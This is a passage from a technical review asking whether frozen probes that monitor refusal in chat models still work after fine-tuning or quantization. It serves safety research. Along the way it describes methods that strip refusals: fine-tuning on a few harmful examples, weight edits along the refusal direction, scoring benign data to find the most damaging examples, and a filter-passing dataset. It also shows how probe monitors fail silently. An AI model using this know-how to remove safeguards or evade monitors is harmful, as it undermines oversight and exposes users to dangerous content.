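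The conclusion is further limited because Duan tested the refusal-compliance probes against prompt labels and did not compare them with the updated models' replies. The safety adapters changed how the model refuses and the probes stayed accurate on those labels, so he writes that "retraining a behavior need not stale its corresponding monitor". But suppose the safety adapter makes a model start refusing 30 of the 75 safe prompts in the test split. A probe that still ranks every unsafe prompt above every safe one keeps a perfect AUC, yet at a threshold between the two groups it misses all 30 new refusals. The result is good evidence that the probes can still tell unsafe prompts from safe ones that sound unsafe after fine-tuning, but it is no evidence that they still predict refusals.

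### A second experiment with larger losses

Bakker and Louizos found bigger losses on the same prompts. They trained ordinary linear probes on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using all 450 XSTest prompts and the same six layers and kind of label as Duan. They set aside 135 prompts for testing and repeated the experiment with three different splits.

They then fine-tuned the models on 256 or 512 examples from BeaverTails, a collection of safe and unsafe requests with replies. Half of the examples were safe and kept their original replies. The other half were unsafe, and they replaced each reply with one of five stock refusals. They trained for one pass through the examples, which means only 32 weight updates for the smaller set. The table gives the average change in AUC over the six layers, three training runs and three splits.

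| Model | Method | 256 examples | 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | LoRA | −0.097 | −0.080 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | QLoRA | −0.093 | −0.098 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA | −0.081 | −0.051 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | QLoRA | −0.048 | −0.058 |

All but one of these averages would count as a big drop by Duan's standard. Doubling the number of examples did not reliably make the drop larger, so keeping the training run short does not guarantee that a probe will still work. QLoRA was not consistently worse than LoRA. Both methods used the same training data here, which makes this a fairer comparison than Duan's and gives reason to doubt that QLoRA is especially harmful to probes.

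Several differences could explain why the two experiments disagree. One is that Duan reports medians, while Bakker and Louizos report means, which a few badly affected layers can drag down. This probably isn't enough to explain the disagreement. In a subset of Duan's data that covers three fine-tuning updates, the median refusal-compliance probe lost only 0.001 to 0.010. If half of his fine-tuned cells lost 0.01, 12% fell from 0.993 to 0.70, and the rest lost just under 0.05, the average loss would be only about 0.06, which is close to the worst case his results allow.

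The choice of model probably matters more. Losses were generally largest on the smaller Qwen model, which Duan did not test. Qwen2.5-7B is the only model in both experiments, and Bakker and Louizos still found losses of 0.048 to 0.081 on it.

The training data may account for much of the remaining difference. Every update in Bakker and Louizos's experiment trained the model to refuse, and half of the target replies came from five short templates. The probe uses activations from the position where the model produces its first word, so training on a few fixed openings could change those activations more than training on varied replies would. This is a guess, and testing it would require training the same model separately on each kind of data.

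When the fine-tuning data include refusals, Bakker and Louizos's set-up is the closer match. Until a test shows otherwise, it is reasonable to expect a loss of 0.05 to 0.10 in AUC. But their result, like Duan's, applies only to prompt labels.

### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chat models with LoRA on 10,000 examples from Alpaca or Dolly, two widely used sets of everyday instructions. They then posed harmful requests and used Llama Guard to judge the replies. The attack success rate is the share of these requests that drew a harmful reply.

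On DirectHarm4, a set of direct harmful requests, the rate for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 11% to 62% after training on Alpaca and to 81% after training on Dolly. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct it rose from 13% to 24% and 79%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 10% to 62% after Alpaca. (Some of the Dolly figures for Qwen match figures for Llama 3 digit for digit, which suggests a copying error, so they are best left aside.)

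The effect depends on which harmful requests the tester uses. After Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on 1,000 random Alpaca examples, the rate rose from 11% to 26% on the DirectHarm4 benchmark but fell from 8% to 5% on HEx-PHI. An operator who checked only HEx-PHI would have concluded that the model had become slightly safer.

To find out what had changed inside the model, Zhang and colleagues computed two directions in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The harmfulness direction is the difference between average activations for harmless and harmful prompts at the last prompt token. For the compliance direction, they paired each harmful prompt $x_i$ with a harmful reply and with a refusal, averaged the activations over each reply's tokens, and subtracted:

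$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(x_i, y_i^{\text{accept}}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(x_i, y_i^{\text{refuse}})$$

In the middle layers, the two directions were almost at right angles. The researchers then ran the DirectHarm4 prompts through the original and fine-tuned models and measured how far the activations lay along each direction. The harmfulness score barely changed, while the compliance score rose much more, starting in the middle layers. In two-dimensional plots of the activations, harmful and harmless prompts were clearly separate before and after training. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned model still recognises harmful requests but is more likely to answer them.

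This is the broken link described in the previous section, caused here by harmless data. The evidence that recognition stays intact is fairly loose, though, because it rests on visual separation in a plot, with no AUC reported. Plotting the new activations is also more like training a new probe on the fine-tuned model than reusing a frozen one, so it doesn't show whether an old probe would still work.

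A probe trained on behaviour labels might do better, because its direction may partly align with the compliance direction. The rise in compliance would then lower its refusal scores, and the probe would correctly predict that the model refuses less often. Experiments would have to show whether the scores fall by the right amount. Zhang and colleagues did not train such a probe, and neither Duan nor Bakker and Louizos used behaviour labels in their XSTest experiments.

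The researchers also used the compliance direction to find the training examples that do the damage. For each instruction, they compared the reply in the training set, $y'$, with the original model's own reply, $y$:

$$\text{shift} = \left(h(y') - h(y)\right)\cdot v$$

In this formula $v$ has length 1. Generating every $y$ would be slow, so they used the activation at the last prompt token in place of $h(y)$. A high score means the training reply pulls the model towards compliance.

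Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the 1,000 Dolly examples with the highest scores raised the attack success rate on DirectHarm4 from 13% to 91%. The rate was 37% after fine-tuning on 1,000 random examples and 2% after fine-tuning on the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones. All three sets were the same size and came from the same harmless collection, so knowing that a dataset is harmless is little help in predicting how it will affect refusals. The damaging examples tended to be open-ended questions with long answers.

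### Training a model out of its refusals

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, offer a different explanation, based on how the model would have responded to each training prompt before fine-tuning. They argue that harmful and harmless fine-tuning can both teach a model to answer where it used to refuse. Suppose a model tends to refuse a harmless prompt, perhaps because its wording resembles a dangerous request. If the training set supplies a normal answer, the model learns to answer instead of refusing, and that habit can spread to harmful requests.

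They tested this by inserting alarming keywords into ordinary instructions while keeping the original harmless answers. Before training, they measured how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused the altered instructions. After training, they counted how many of 520 harmful requests it answered without a refusal phrase.

| Keywords inserted | Refusals of training prompts before fine-tuning | Harmful requests answered after fine-tuning |
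|---|---|---|
| One, at a random position | 33% | 11% |
| Four, at random positions | 91% | 69% |
| Four, at the end | 94% | 5% |

The two versions with four keywords triggered almost the same number of refusals at first, but had very different effects on harmful requests. When the keywords always come at the end, the model can learn to ignore that part of the prompt without changing its other refusals. It can't do this when the keywords are scattered, so it has to become less inclined to refuse in general. A single scattered keyword had little effect, apparently because the model seldom refused those prompts to begin with. Each condition had only one training run, so the large differences are more reliable than the exact figures.

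The researchers then built a dataset called SafeOff. They rewrote whole instructions to make the model more likely to refuse them, and again kept the original harmless answers. Llama Guard flagged none of the examples. A language model scored replies to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help). Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 2.82 after training on SafeOff, 1.13 after training on the ordinary version of the data, and 4.64 after training on openly harmful examples.

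A more controlled comparison used four rewrites of the same 100 instructions. The original model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the prompts in the four sets. After fine-tuning on each set, the average harm scores were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, respectively. The answers were identical across the sets, so the differences in harm scores came from the prompts alone.

Something similar could happen when a developer tries to fix excessive caution by training the model to answer harmless prompts it wrongly refuses. An operator can check for this risk in advance by running the original model on the fine-tuning prompts and counting its refusals. A high count is a warning, but the keyword experiment shows that it doesn't determine the outcome. Nor does a low count rule out the risk, since Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that a model can also become more compliant through examples it would have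 answered anyway.

Checking harmless prompts after training would not have exposed the problem, because the SafeOff model refused 3.5% of ordinary instructions and the original refused 3.0%. The large change was in SafeOff's replies to harmful requests, so a test of a refusal probe has to include the new model's replies to such requests.

Wang, Hu and colleagues found that 1,000 ordinary examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca barely weakened safety, which seems to conflict with the large effects in *DataShield*. The two studies used different measures, different versions of Alpaca and only partly overlapping sets of harmful requests. In *DataShield*, the largest effects of unselected data also came after training on ten times as many examples. Ordinary data can clearly weaken refusals, but the effect has no typical size.

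### A pull back towards earlier behaviour

Safety training usually comes after a far longer period of learning to continue text. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (Poppi and Lukas, 2026) proposes that this history explains why unrelated training can undo safety training. In this account, the long early phase establishes a dominant pattern of behaviour, safety training moves the model a short distance away from it, and further fine-tuning tends to pull the model back.

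One study compared the change in activations during harmless fine-tuning with a "reversion direction" defined from the model's training history. The cosine similarity was 0.43 after the first weight update and 0.65 by step 20. All 24 measurements, taken at various steps of several runs, exceeded the 99th percentile for random directions. This is a rather weak test, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so two real changes can be more similar than random vectors would be.

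An intervention provides stronger evidence that the reversion direction causes part of the loss of safety. When Poppi and Lukas blocked movement along it, harmfulness at the end of training was 8.5% instead of 19.0%, and the model learned its task almost as well. They do not claim that it is the only direction that matters for safety, and others may contribute to the remaining 8.5%.

If fine-tuning has a general pull on activations, training on different harmless datasets should shift them partly in the same direction, and some of that shift would be predictable before training. A linear probe's scores would reflect only the part of the shift along the probe's weight vector, so the model could become less likely to refuse without any change in the scores.

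### When refusals return by another route

Ordinary fine-tuning can also restore refusals. Some developers remove a model's refusals by editing its weights, using the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues identified. If $d$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, the edit changes every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream:

$$W' = W - dd^{\top}W$$

The new matrix's output has no component along $d$. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) made such edits to five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used the full edit on three Llama models and a weaker version on the other two. They then trained every weight in each model for 1,024 steps on OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset.

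The edit cut the average refusal rate on 100 harmful requests from 90% to 6%. After the training it was back up to 61%. The cause was probably a small number of refusals in OpenOrca, which the researchers estimate at about one example in a thousand. Reinforcement learning on a different dataset left the rate at 7%. There, a reward model gave harmful replies low scores, but the training included no written refusals to imitate. (The two procedures differed in too many ways to show that one method is inherently gentler than the other.)

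This result complicates the idea that models tend to revert towards their early training. The models did return to earlier behaviour after the instruction training, but that behaviour was refusal, and they didn't return at all after reinforcement learning. The content of the new training seems to matter at least as much as the model's history.

Glass and colleagues also ran the same instruction training on the unedited models. The models' average refusal rate rose from 90% to 94%, mostly because of one model, SOLAR-10.7B. Full fine-tuning on OpenOrca, a general dataset, therefore preserved refusals, while Zhang and colleagues' much smaller LoRA updates on Dolly coincided with a collapse in safety. The refusals in OpenOrca may explain the difference. The number of weights that training can change doesn't reliably predict how refusals will change.

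The most important finding for probes is that refusals returned without the edit being undone. Glass and colleagues compared how strongly the matrices wrote along $d$ before the edit, after it, and after fine-tuning:

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert d^{\top}W_{\text{fine-tuned}}\rVert - \lVert d^{\top}W_{\text{edited}}\rVert}{\lVert d^{\top}W_{\text{original}}\rVert - \lVert d^{\top}W_{\text{edited}}\rVert}$$

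A value of 0 means that the edit is intact, and 1 means that the original strength has returned. No run exceeded 0.02. Training changed the weights 2.9 times as much along $d$ as along random directions, but these changes did not much resemble the pattern that the edit had removed, so the model appears to refuse by a different mechanism after training.

The difference-of-means probe from the first section uses $d$ as its weights. In a fully edited Llama model, no matrix writes along $d$, so the probe gives every prompt the same score. After fine-tuning, the matrices write along $d$ at no more than about 2% of their original strength, yet the three Llama models again refuse 45–63% of the harmful requests. At its old threshold, the probe would almost certainly make the same prediction for every prompt, though it might still rank some prompts correctly. Glass and colleagues suspect that the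 old direction no longer controls the restored refusals, but they did not test this.

A probe fitted by logistic regression usually also puts weight on directions other than $d$, so it may retain more of its signal. For either kind of probe, the original model's refusal direction is a poor starting point once someone has edited the model along that direction and then trained it further. The operator should collect the new model's replies to harmful requests, label the refusals and train a new probe on them.

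## After fine-tuning on harmful examples

A harmful training example pairs a dangerous request with a reply that fulfils it. Fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken a model's refusals by accident, but fine-tuning on a handful of harmful examples can remove most refusals.

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, fine-tuned five chat models with LoRA on ten synthetic harmful examples. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then complied with 69–75% of the harmful requests in three test sets, none of which included the training examples. The other four models, from the Gemma and Qwen families, complied with 68–79%. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, was about as vulnerable as the smallest, with 2 billion. After fine-tuning on harmless medical questions instead, Llama complied with 33–38%.

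A probe that predicted refusals well on the original Llama would now be wrong about most harmful requests. Its errors would not show whether the model still detects harm and, if so, whether the old probe can still read that signal.

### Four measures of displacement

Asif and Amiri's explanation is that harmful training displaces the part of activation space that refusal depends on. They build on *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025), which found that several distinct directions can drive refusal. Before fine-tuning, they find $k$ such directions at a chosen layer, represented as perpendicular unit vectors. These vectors span the refusal subspace and form the columns of a matrix $B_0$. The Llama analysis uses $k = 4$.

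The first measure is the size of an activation's projection onto this subspace:

$$\lVert z \rVert = \lVert B_0^{\top} h \rVert$$

A fall in this number for harmful prompts means that they activate the original refusal directions less strongly. The second measure, alignment, is the cosine between the activation and its own projection. Since the projection is at right angles to whatever is left over, the cosine simplifies to a ratio of lengths:

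$$\text{Align} = \frac{\lVert B_0^{\top} h \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

Suppose $h = (3, 4, 12)$ and the refusal subspace consists of the first two coordinates. The projection $(3, 4)$ has length 5 and the whole activation has length 13, so alignment is 5/13, or about 0.38. If training changes the activation to $(0, 5, 12)$, the projection length and alignment stay the same, but the score of a probe that reads only the first coordinate falls from 3 to 0. Neither measure can detect movement within the subspace, so an operator still has to run the probe.

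For the third measure, subspace drift, Asif and Amiri repeat the search on the fine-tuned model, which gives a new matrix $B_t$, and compare the two:

$$\text{Drift} = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\lVert B_0^{\top} B_t \rVert_*$$

$\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Here the singular values are the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces, so drift is 1 minus the average cosine. It is 0 if the subspaces coincide and 1 if they are at right angles. With a single direction, it reduces to $1 - |\cos\theta|$.

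The last measure, interference, is about the training updates. One step with learning rate $\eta$ on the task loss changes an activation by roughly $\Delta h = -\eta\nabla_h \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$. Interference is the share of that change, by length, that lies in the refusal subspace:

$$\text{Interference} = \frac{\lVert B_0 B_0^{\top}\Delta h \rVert}{\lVert \Delta h \rVert}$$

A random change to a 4,096-dimensional activation would score about $\sqrt{4/4096}$, or 0.03, against a four-dimensional subspace. The score doesn't depend on the sign of the change, so an update that strengthened refusals would also count as interference.

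### What moved in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct

The table follows harmful prompts through training. Projected length is relative to the original model.

| Checkpoint | Projected length | Alignment | Drift | Interference | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 11% |
| 200 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 17% |
| 400 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 23% |
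| 700 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 41% |

The final figures match Asif and Amiri's for representation fine-tuning (ReFT) at layer 16. ReFT learns small edits to the model's activations without changing its weights, which probably explains why the attack success rate ends at 41%, compared with 69–75% for LoRA.

The average harmful prompt was about 24° from the refusal subspace before fine-tuning and about 51° from it after. The subspace also rotated. Its drift of 0.31 means an average cosine of 0.69, or about 46° if all four angles are equal. Drift was largest at layer 16, but it was still 0.21 at layer 8 and 0.22 at layer 24, so reading the probe at either of those layers would not have avoided the problem.

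The table's five columns amount to fewer than five independent pieces of evidence. Projected length and alignment both fell by about a third. Alignment is projected length divided by total length, so total length hardly changed and both columns reflect the same drop in projected length. All the measures also change steadily during training, and anything else that changed steadily would track the attack success rate just as closely, whether or not it caused the harm.

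The starting alignment of 0.91 is also surprising. It means that four directions out of 4,096 account for 83% of an activation's squared length, which is high for a subspace specific to refusal. Besides refusal, the subspace may capture a large component that all prompts share, in which case part of the measured displacement has nothing to do with refusal.

Asif and Amiri also checked how harmful prompts were distributed across the four directions. In the original model, each direction had about a quarter. After training, the first had 46% and the fourth 14%. Combining these shares with the drop in projected length suggests, roughly, that the average harmful activation grew by about 8% along the first direction and shrank by about two-thirds along the fourth. Two frozen probes at the same layer could therefore be affected very differently, depending on their weights.

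### Harm stays readable after refusals stop

None of these measures shows whether the fine-tuned model can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* tested this on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, all of which can write code. The researchers fine-tuned each model with QLoRA on 300 harmful request-reply pairs. They then fitted separate probes at every layer of the original and fine-tuned versions. The probes used activations at the last prompt token for 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests about cybersecurity.

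In the late layers, AUC stayed above 0.97 for all three models, and the curves for the original and fine-tuned versions were nearly identical. Yet the fine-tuned models complied with 97–98% of the harmful requests in a cybersecurity test set, up from 8–31% before fine-tuning. The models still encoded the difference between harmful and harmless requests but no longer acted on it.

The five original models complied with 52% of requests for malicious code on average across three test sets, compared with 95% after fine-tuning. So a harm detector would have been a poor predictor of refusals for these requests even before fine-tuning.

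Each probe in this experiment was trained on the same fine-tuned model it was tested on, so its AUC doesn't show that a frozen probe would work. The harmfulness direction rotated by 54.4° on average, but by 69° in Llama-3.1-8B and 72° in Llama-3.2-3B. By the Gaussian formula, a 72° rotation would reduce a frozen probe's AUC from 0.97 to about 0.72. Lee and colleagues provide more direct evidence from frozen probes, which could still rank prompts after harmful training, though most failed at their old thresholds. Some of the AUC in both experiments may come from the prompts' wording.

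*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* also looked for damage to individual neurons. It selected neurons that were more active on harmful requests in the original models and found that 44–55% of them were less active after the harmful training. Random changes would also make about half of them less active, so this is little evidence that the training suppresses the detection of harm.

Surprisingly, fine-tuning on harmful examples also raised the average refusal rate on the safe prompts in XSTest from 4% to 59%. It is unclear why training a model to comply would have this effect, and the result needs replication. If it holds up, a frozen harm detector used to predict such a model's refusals would wrongly predict refusals of harmful requests that the model answers, and would miss refusals of harmless ones.

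### Replies that open with a refusal and then comply

A refusal can fail at the first word or later in the reply. The collapse in refusal openings described earlier happens at the first word. After training on general harmful examples, the researchers measured it on 48 harmful requests by summing the probabilities of 22 openings.

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B failed in a different way after training on harmful examples about code. The probability of a refusal opening was still at least 0.3 for all 110 harmful test requests, and above 0.6 for 100 of them. But in 83 of the 110 cases, the model began with a refusal and then produced harmful content. This happened for 22 of the 32 requests where the probability was above 0.9. The two measurements used different test prompts, so the training sets can't be compared exactly, but the results show that harmful training can remove the rest of a refusal while leaving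 its opening in place.

A probe at the last prompt token may correctly predict that the reply will open with a refusal but fail to predict the harmful help that follows. A labelling rule that looks for refusal phrases near the start of a reply would make the same mistake, so the probe would agree with the labels and look accurate. After any training that may have included harmful examples, the operator should judge whole replies.

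### Separate signals for harmfulness and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that harmfulness and refusal are separate signals, each clearest at a different token. This would explain how a model can stop refusing but still detect harm.

Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the last token of the user's request were grouped by whether the request was harmful, while activations at the last token of the chat template were grouped by whether the model refused. Harmful requests that the model answered resembled refused harmful requests at the first position and answered harmless requests at the second. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern.

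Deleting the template tokens after the request also made models refuse far less often, which suggests that refusal often forms at those tokens. Zhao and colleagues report that in Llama 2, the cosine between the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction was only about 0.1, so the two are nearly perpendicular.

However, the probes in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly using activations at the last prompt token. Comparing an activation with group averages mostly picks up the largest difference between the groups, while a trained probe can also find a smaller one.

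Adding either direction to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues needed another test to tell the directions apart. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". This is good evidence that the direction represents harm, because a direction that only encouraged refusal would have made "No" more likely.

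Adding the refusal direction left the answer at "No", and Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's judgement had not changed. This part of the test is weaker because "No" is itself a refusal-like word, so the refusal direction might have produced it whatever the model's judgement was. In a discussion of the work, the researchers told a reader that the direction may act shallowly, by triggering words of refusal. They left open whether models represent a decision to decline at all.

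Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions had "minimal impact" on the harmfulness signal. Their detector, Latent Guard, classifies a request by whether its activation resembles those of harmful or harmless requests, and they report that it withstands this kind of fine-tuning. This suggests that an old probe may still work as a harm detector, especially if it reads the last token of the request. Such a probe would be a poor choice for predicting refusals, because the activation it reads comes before the tokens where refusal seems to form.

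The separation may also explain why the topic of the harmful examples matters so little. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary between categories of harm, while refusal directions are more consistent. They suggest that fine-tuning mainly changes the shared refusal signal, so training on one kind of harm weakens refusals of the others. Consistent with this, *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* found that training Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on general harmful requests raised its compliance with malicious code requests to 92–98%, more than either of two training sets about harmful code did. An operator should therefore test refusals in every category the probe covers, whatever the harmful examples were about.

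### Displacement or a broken link?

Asif and Amiri argue that the model refuses less often because training displaces the directions that produce refusal. Zhao and colleagues' results, and those in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, instead suggest that the model still recognises harm but that this recognition no longer leads to refusal.

The explanations are compatible if the displacement mainly affects refusal. A model could keep its harmfulness signal while the activations of harmful prompts move away from the refusal directions, and that movement would break the link between the signal and refusal.

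The 54.4° rotation looks like a problem for this view, because it concerns the direction between harmful and harmless prompts, which Zhao and colleagues found to be stable. But the two signals may be mixed together in that direction. Suppose that, at the last prompt token, the difference between the average harmful and harmless activation has a harmfulness part of length $a$ and a refusal part of length $b$, at right angles to each other. If training removes the refusal part and leaves the harmfulness part alone, the difference turns by

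$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)$$

If the refusal part is 1.4 times as long as the harmfulness part, the direction can rotate by 54.4° even though the model represents harm exactly as before.

Nobody seems to have tested this simple model. In it, removing the refusal part also brings the two groups closer together, to 58% of their original distance, so a new probe should do worse on the fine-tuned model. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* found almost no such loss. The model can still fit that result if the groups were very far apart at first, since an AUC of 0.999 would fall only to about 0.96. Otherwise, part of the rotation must have another cause.

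Asif and Amiri's own data also suggest that a model can still recognise harmful requests after fine-tuning. They scored whether each reply showed awareness that the request was harmful or inappropriate. After LoRA training on ten harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused only 25–31% of harmful requests, but its awareness score was still about 0.89 out of 1. The score should have fallen much further if the model could no longer recognise harm.

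Harmful training most likely shifts the refusal signal and leaves the harmfulness signal largely intact. A frozen probe that uses both signals would then become less accurate at detecting harm. A probe that uses only the harmfulness signal would still classify prompts as harmful or harmless accurately, but it would predict refusals that the fine-tuned model no longer gives.

### Holding the refusal directions in place

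A correlation between displacement and lost refusals can't show that one causes the other. A better test is to prevent the displacement during training and see whether the model still refuses.

Asif and Amiri's method, RefusalGuard, adds a penalty to ReFT. If $h$ is an activation before the learned edit and $\tilde h$ the activation after it, the training loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert B_0 B_0^{\top}(\tilde h - h) \rVert^2$$

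where the average runs over the edited tokens, and the method sums the penalty over the edited layers. The penalty discourages changes within the original refusal subspace and leaves training free to make changes elsewhere. The table shows what happened in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the weight $\lambda$ increased.

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Alignment | Drift | Attack success rate | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
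| 0 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 41% | 0.781 |
| 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.23 | 27% | 0.779 |
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 17% | 0.776 |
| 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 12% | 0.772 |
| 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 9% | 0.764 |
| 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 7% | 0.749 |

This comparison is the best evidence that displacement matters, because the rows differ only in the penalty. At the highest setting, the attack success rate was 7%, as in the original model, and the task score was 0.032 lower than without the penalty. At a weight of 0.10, the penalty prevented about 85% of the rise in attack success rate and lowered the task score by only 0.009.

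Asif and Amiri's headline comparison looks more impressive but is harder to interpret, because it changes the fine-tuning method as well as adding the penalty. After training on ten harmful examples, attack success rates on Llama were 1–2% with RefusalGuard and 69–75% with ordinary LoRA. These rates are also lower than any in the table above, so the two experiments must have used different tests or settings. The loss of accuracy was larger too, with scores of 67.0% instead of 76.0% on grade-school mathematics and 64.0% instead of 70.5% on a set of reasoning questions. With harmless training data, the loss was only about 2 points.

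Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, ran a similar test with one refusal direction per layer. They recomputed each direction during training and found that it turned fastest in the first pass through the data. Their method, ProCon, penalises changes in how far the activations of the training replies extend along the original direction $r$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{l}\sum_{j}\left| r^{(l)\top}x_{j,\text{now}}^{(l)} - r^{(l)\top}x_{j,\text{start}}^{(l)} \right|$$

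The sums cover every layer $l$ and every token $j$ of the reply. Du and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat on about 16,700 reasoning and dialogue examples, plus 100 harmful ones. They measured attack success on six sets of harmful requests, including some disguised ones. The early constraint in the table is a strong penalty that applies only to the first few passes through the data, before a full round of unconstrained training.

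| Training | Attack success rate | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.1% | 41.6% |
| No protection | 67.1% | 66.6% |
| Light constraint throughout | 56.0% | 65.6% |
| Strong early constraint | 39.8% | 66.8% |
| 1,000 safety examples, no constraint | 46.4% | 65.0% |
| Strong early constraint and safety examples | 15.2% | 66.6% |

The early constraint prevented about 45% of the rise in attack success without reducing task accuracy. This is evidence that displacement causes part of the rise, though a smaller part than Asif and Amiri's results suggest. The constraint worked much better when combined with the safety examples, which pair harmful requests with safe replies. A strong constraint throughout training reduced attack success more than a light one, but the model learned its task less well.

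This is only partly a test of harmful training. Fine-tuning on the same data without the 100 harmful examples already produced an attack success rate of 61.2%, so most of the damage came from the harmless examples. The harmful examples had a clearer effect on replies to undisguised requests. On one set of these requests, they raised the average harmfulness of replies from 2.02 to 3.42 on a scale from 1 to 5. The light constraint gave no protection on this set (3.58), while the strong early constraint lowered the score to 2.72.

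Several differences could explain why ProCon prevented less of the damage than RefusalGuard. ProCon protects one direction rather than four, and its best version lifts the constraint before most of the training. The models, data and fine-tuning methods also differ. The number of constrained layers matters too. In a comparison on harmless data, Llama 2's attack success rate was 48% when Du and colleagues constrained only the last layer and 29% when they constrained every layer.

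Both methods assume that training can safely change everything outside the protected directions. Wollschläger and colleagues found that intervening on one direction can still affect another at right angles to it, because later layers may combine the two. A model could therefore lose refusals even if its refusal subspace stayed fixed.

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* presents a method called SafeHold, which also trains the model on eight harmful prompts at every update. This training keeps the probabilities of the first reply token close to the original model's and teaches the model to write a complete refusal. Across five models, SafeHold cut the average attack success rate from 95% to 23%. It also reduced the average rotation of the harmfulness direction from 54.4° to 20.4°, even though it doesn't constrain activations or target that angle. Preserving the behaviour thus preserves much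 of the geometry, so a small rotation in a safe model is not evidence that preserving the geometry made it safe.

Testing SafeHold's components separately also shows where refusals fail. Preserving only the first-token probabilities left the attack success rate at 72%, and training only on complete refusals left it at 43%. Combining the two did not harm the models' coding. They solved 48% of a standard set of programming problems, compared with 42% for the original models and 38% after unprotected training.

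*HARC* tests the link between the harmfulness and refusal directions with a fine-tuning method that ties them together. It reports better safety with no loss of general ability, as would be expected if refusals fail when the two signals are no longer linked. No experiment so far has held only the harmfulness direction fixed in one run and only the refusal direction fixed in another, which would show more clearly which shift causes refusals to fail.

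These methods may also make an old probe easier to reuse. By the Gaussian formula, a frozen probe would keep 94% of its separation after a rotation of 20.4°, and an AUC of 0.97 would fall only to about 0.96. The probe's refusal predictions would still need checking, because the models trained with SafeHold complied with 6% to 45% of harmful requests, depending on the model and the test set.

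## After quantization

Quantization rounds a model's weights without any training, so it isn't meant to change what the model refuses. Frozen probes usually stay accurate afterwards, but their scores don't reliably show how the model's refusal rate has changed. Some 4-bit models refuse as often as the original, some refuse more, and some refuse far less.

### Frozen probes mostly keep their accuracy

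Quantization was the only change to the model in 840 cells of Duan's benchmark. Sixteen of these cells (1.9%) had big drops, and none was an operational failure.

| Quantization | Models | Cells | Median change in AUC | Big drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 and NF4 (8 and 4 bits) | Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-7B | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% |
| GPTQ and AWQ | Qwen2.5-7B | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% |
| W8A8 | Qwen2.5-7B | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% |

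By the Gaussian formula, a probe that starts at an AUC of 0.946 and loses 0.006 keeps about 97% of its separation. The result doesn't depend on Duan's choice of threshold, since fewer than 7% of the cells lost even 0.03. Losses were small at every depth. Even if all 16 large drops came from the refusal-compliance probes, the rate for those probes would be only 7.6%.

Bakker and Louizos found one exception, Qwen2.5-3B. Its XSTest probes lost 0.036 in AUC after NF4 quantization and 0.023 after INT8, compared with 0.002 and 0.003 on Qwen2.5-7B. The model's small size is probably not the whole reason, because Duan's Gemma model is smaller and at most 7 of its 240 cells had large drops. Most of the loss on Qwen2.5-3B was in one of the six layers tested. If that layer accounted for all of the NF4 loss, its probe lost about 0.2 in AUC, which would make it useless for most purposes. An operator should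 therefore test the probe at the layer it reads.

Both studies use prompt labels, so they answer only the first of the two questions, whether the probe still detects the same property.

### The refusal direction barely turns

*Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) repeated Arditi and colleagues' search for the refusal direction on compressed copies of Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After 8-bit quantization and after AWQ, the search found the direction at the same layer and token position as in the original models. The new direction had a cosine of 0.990–0.996 with the old one, an angle of 5° to 8°. With so small a rotation, a frozen probe would keep at least 99% of its separation.

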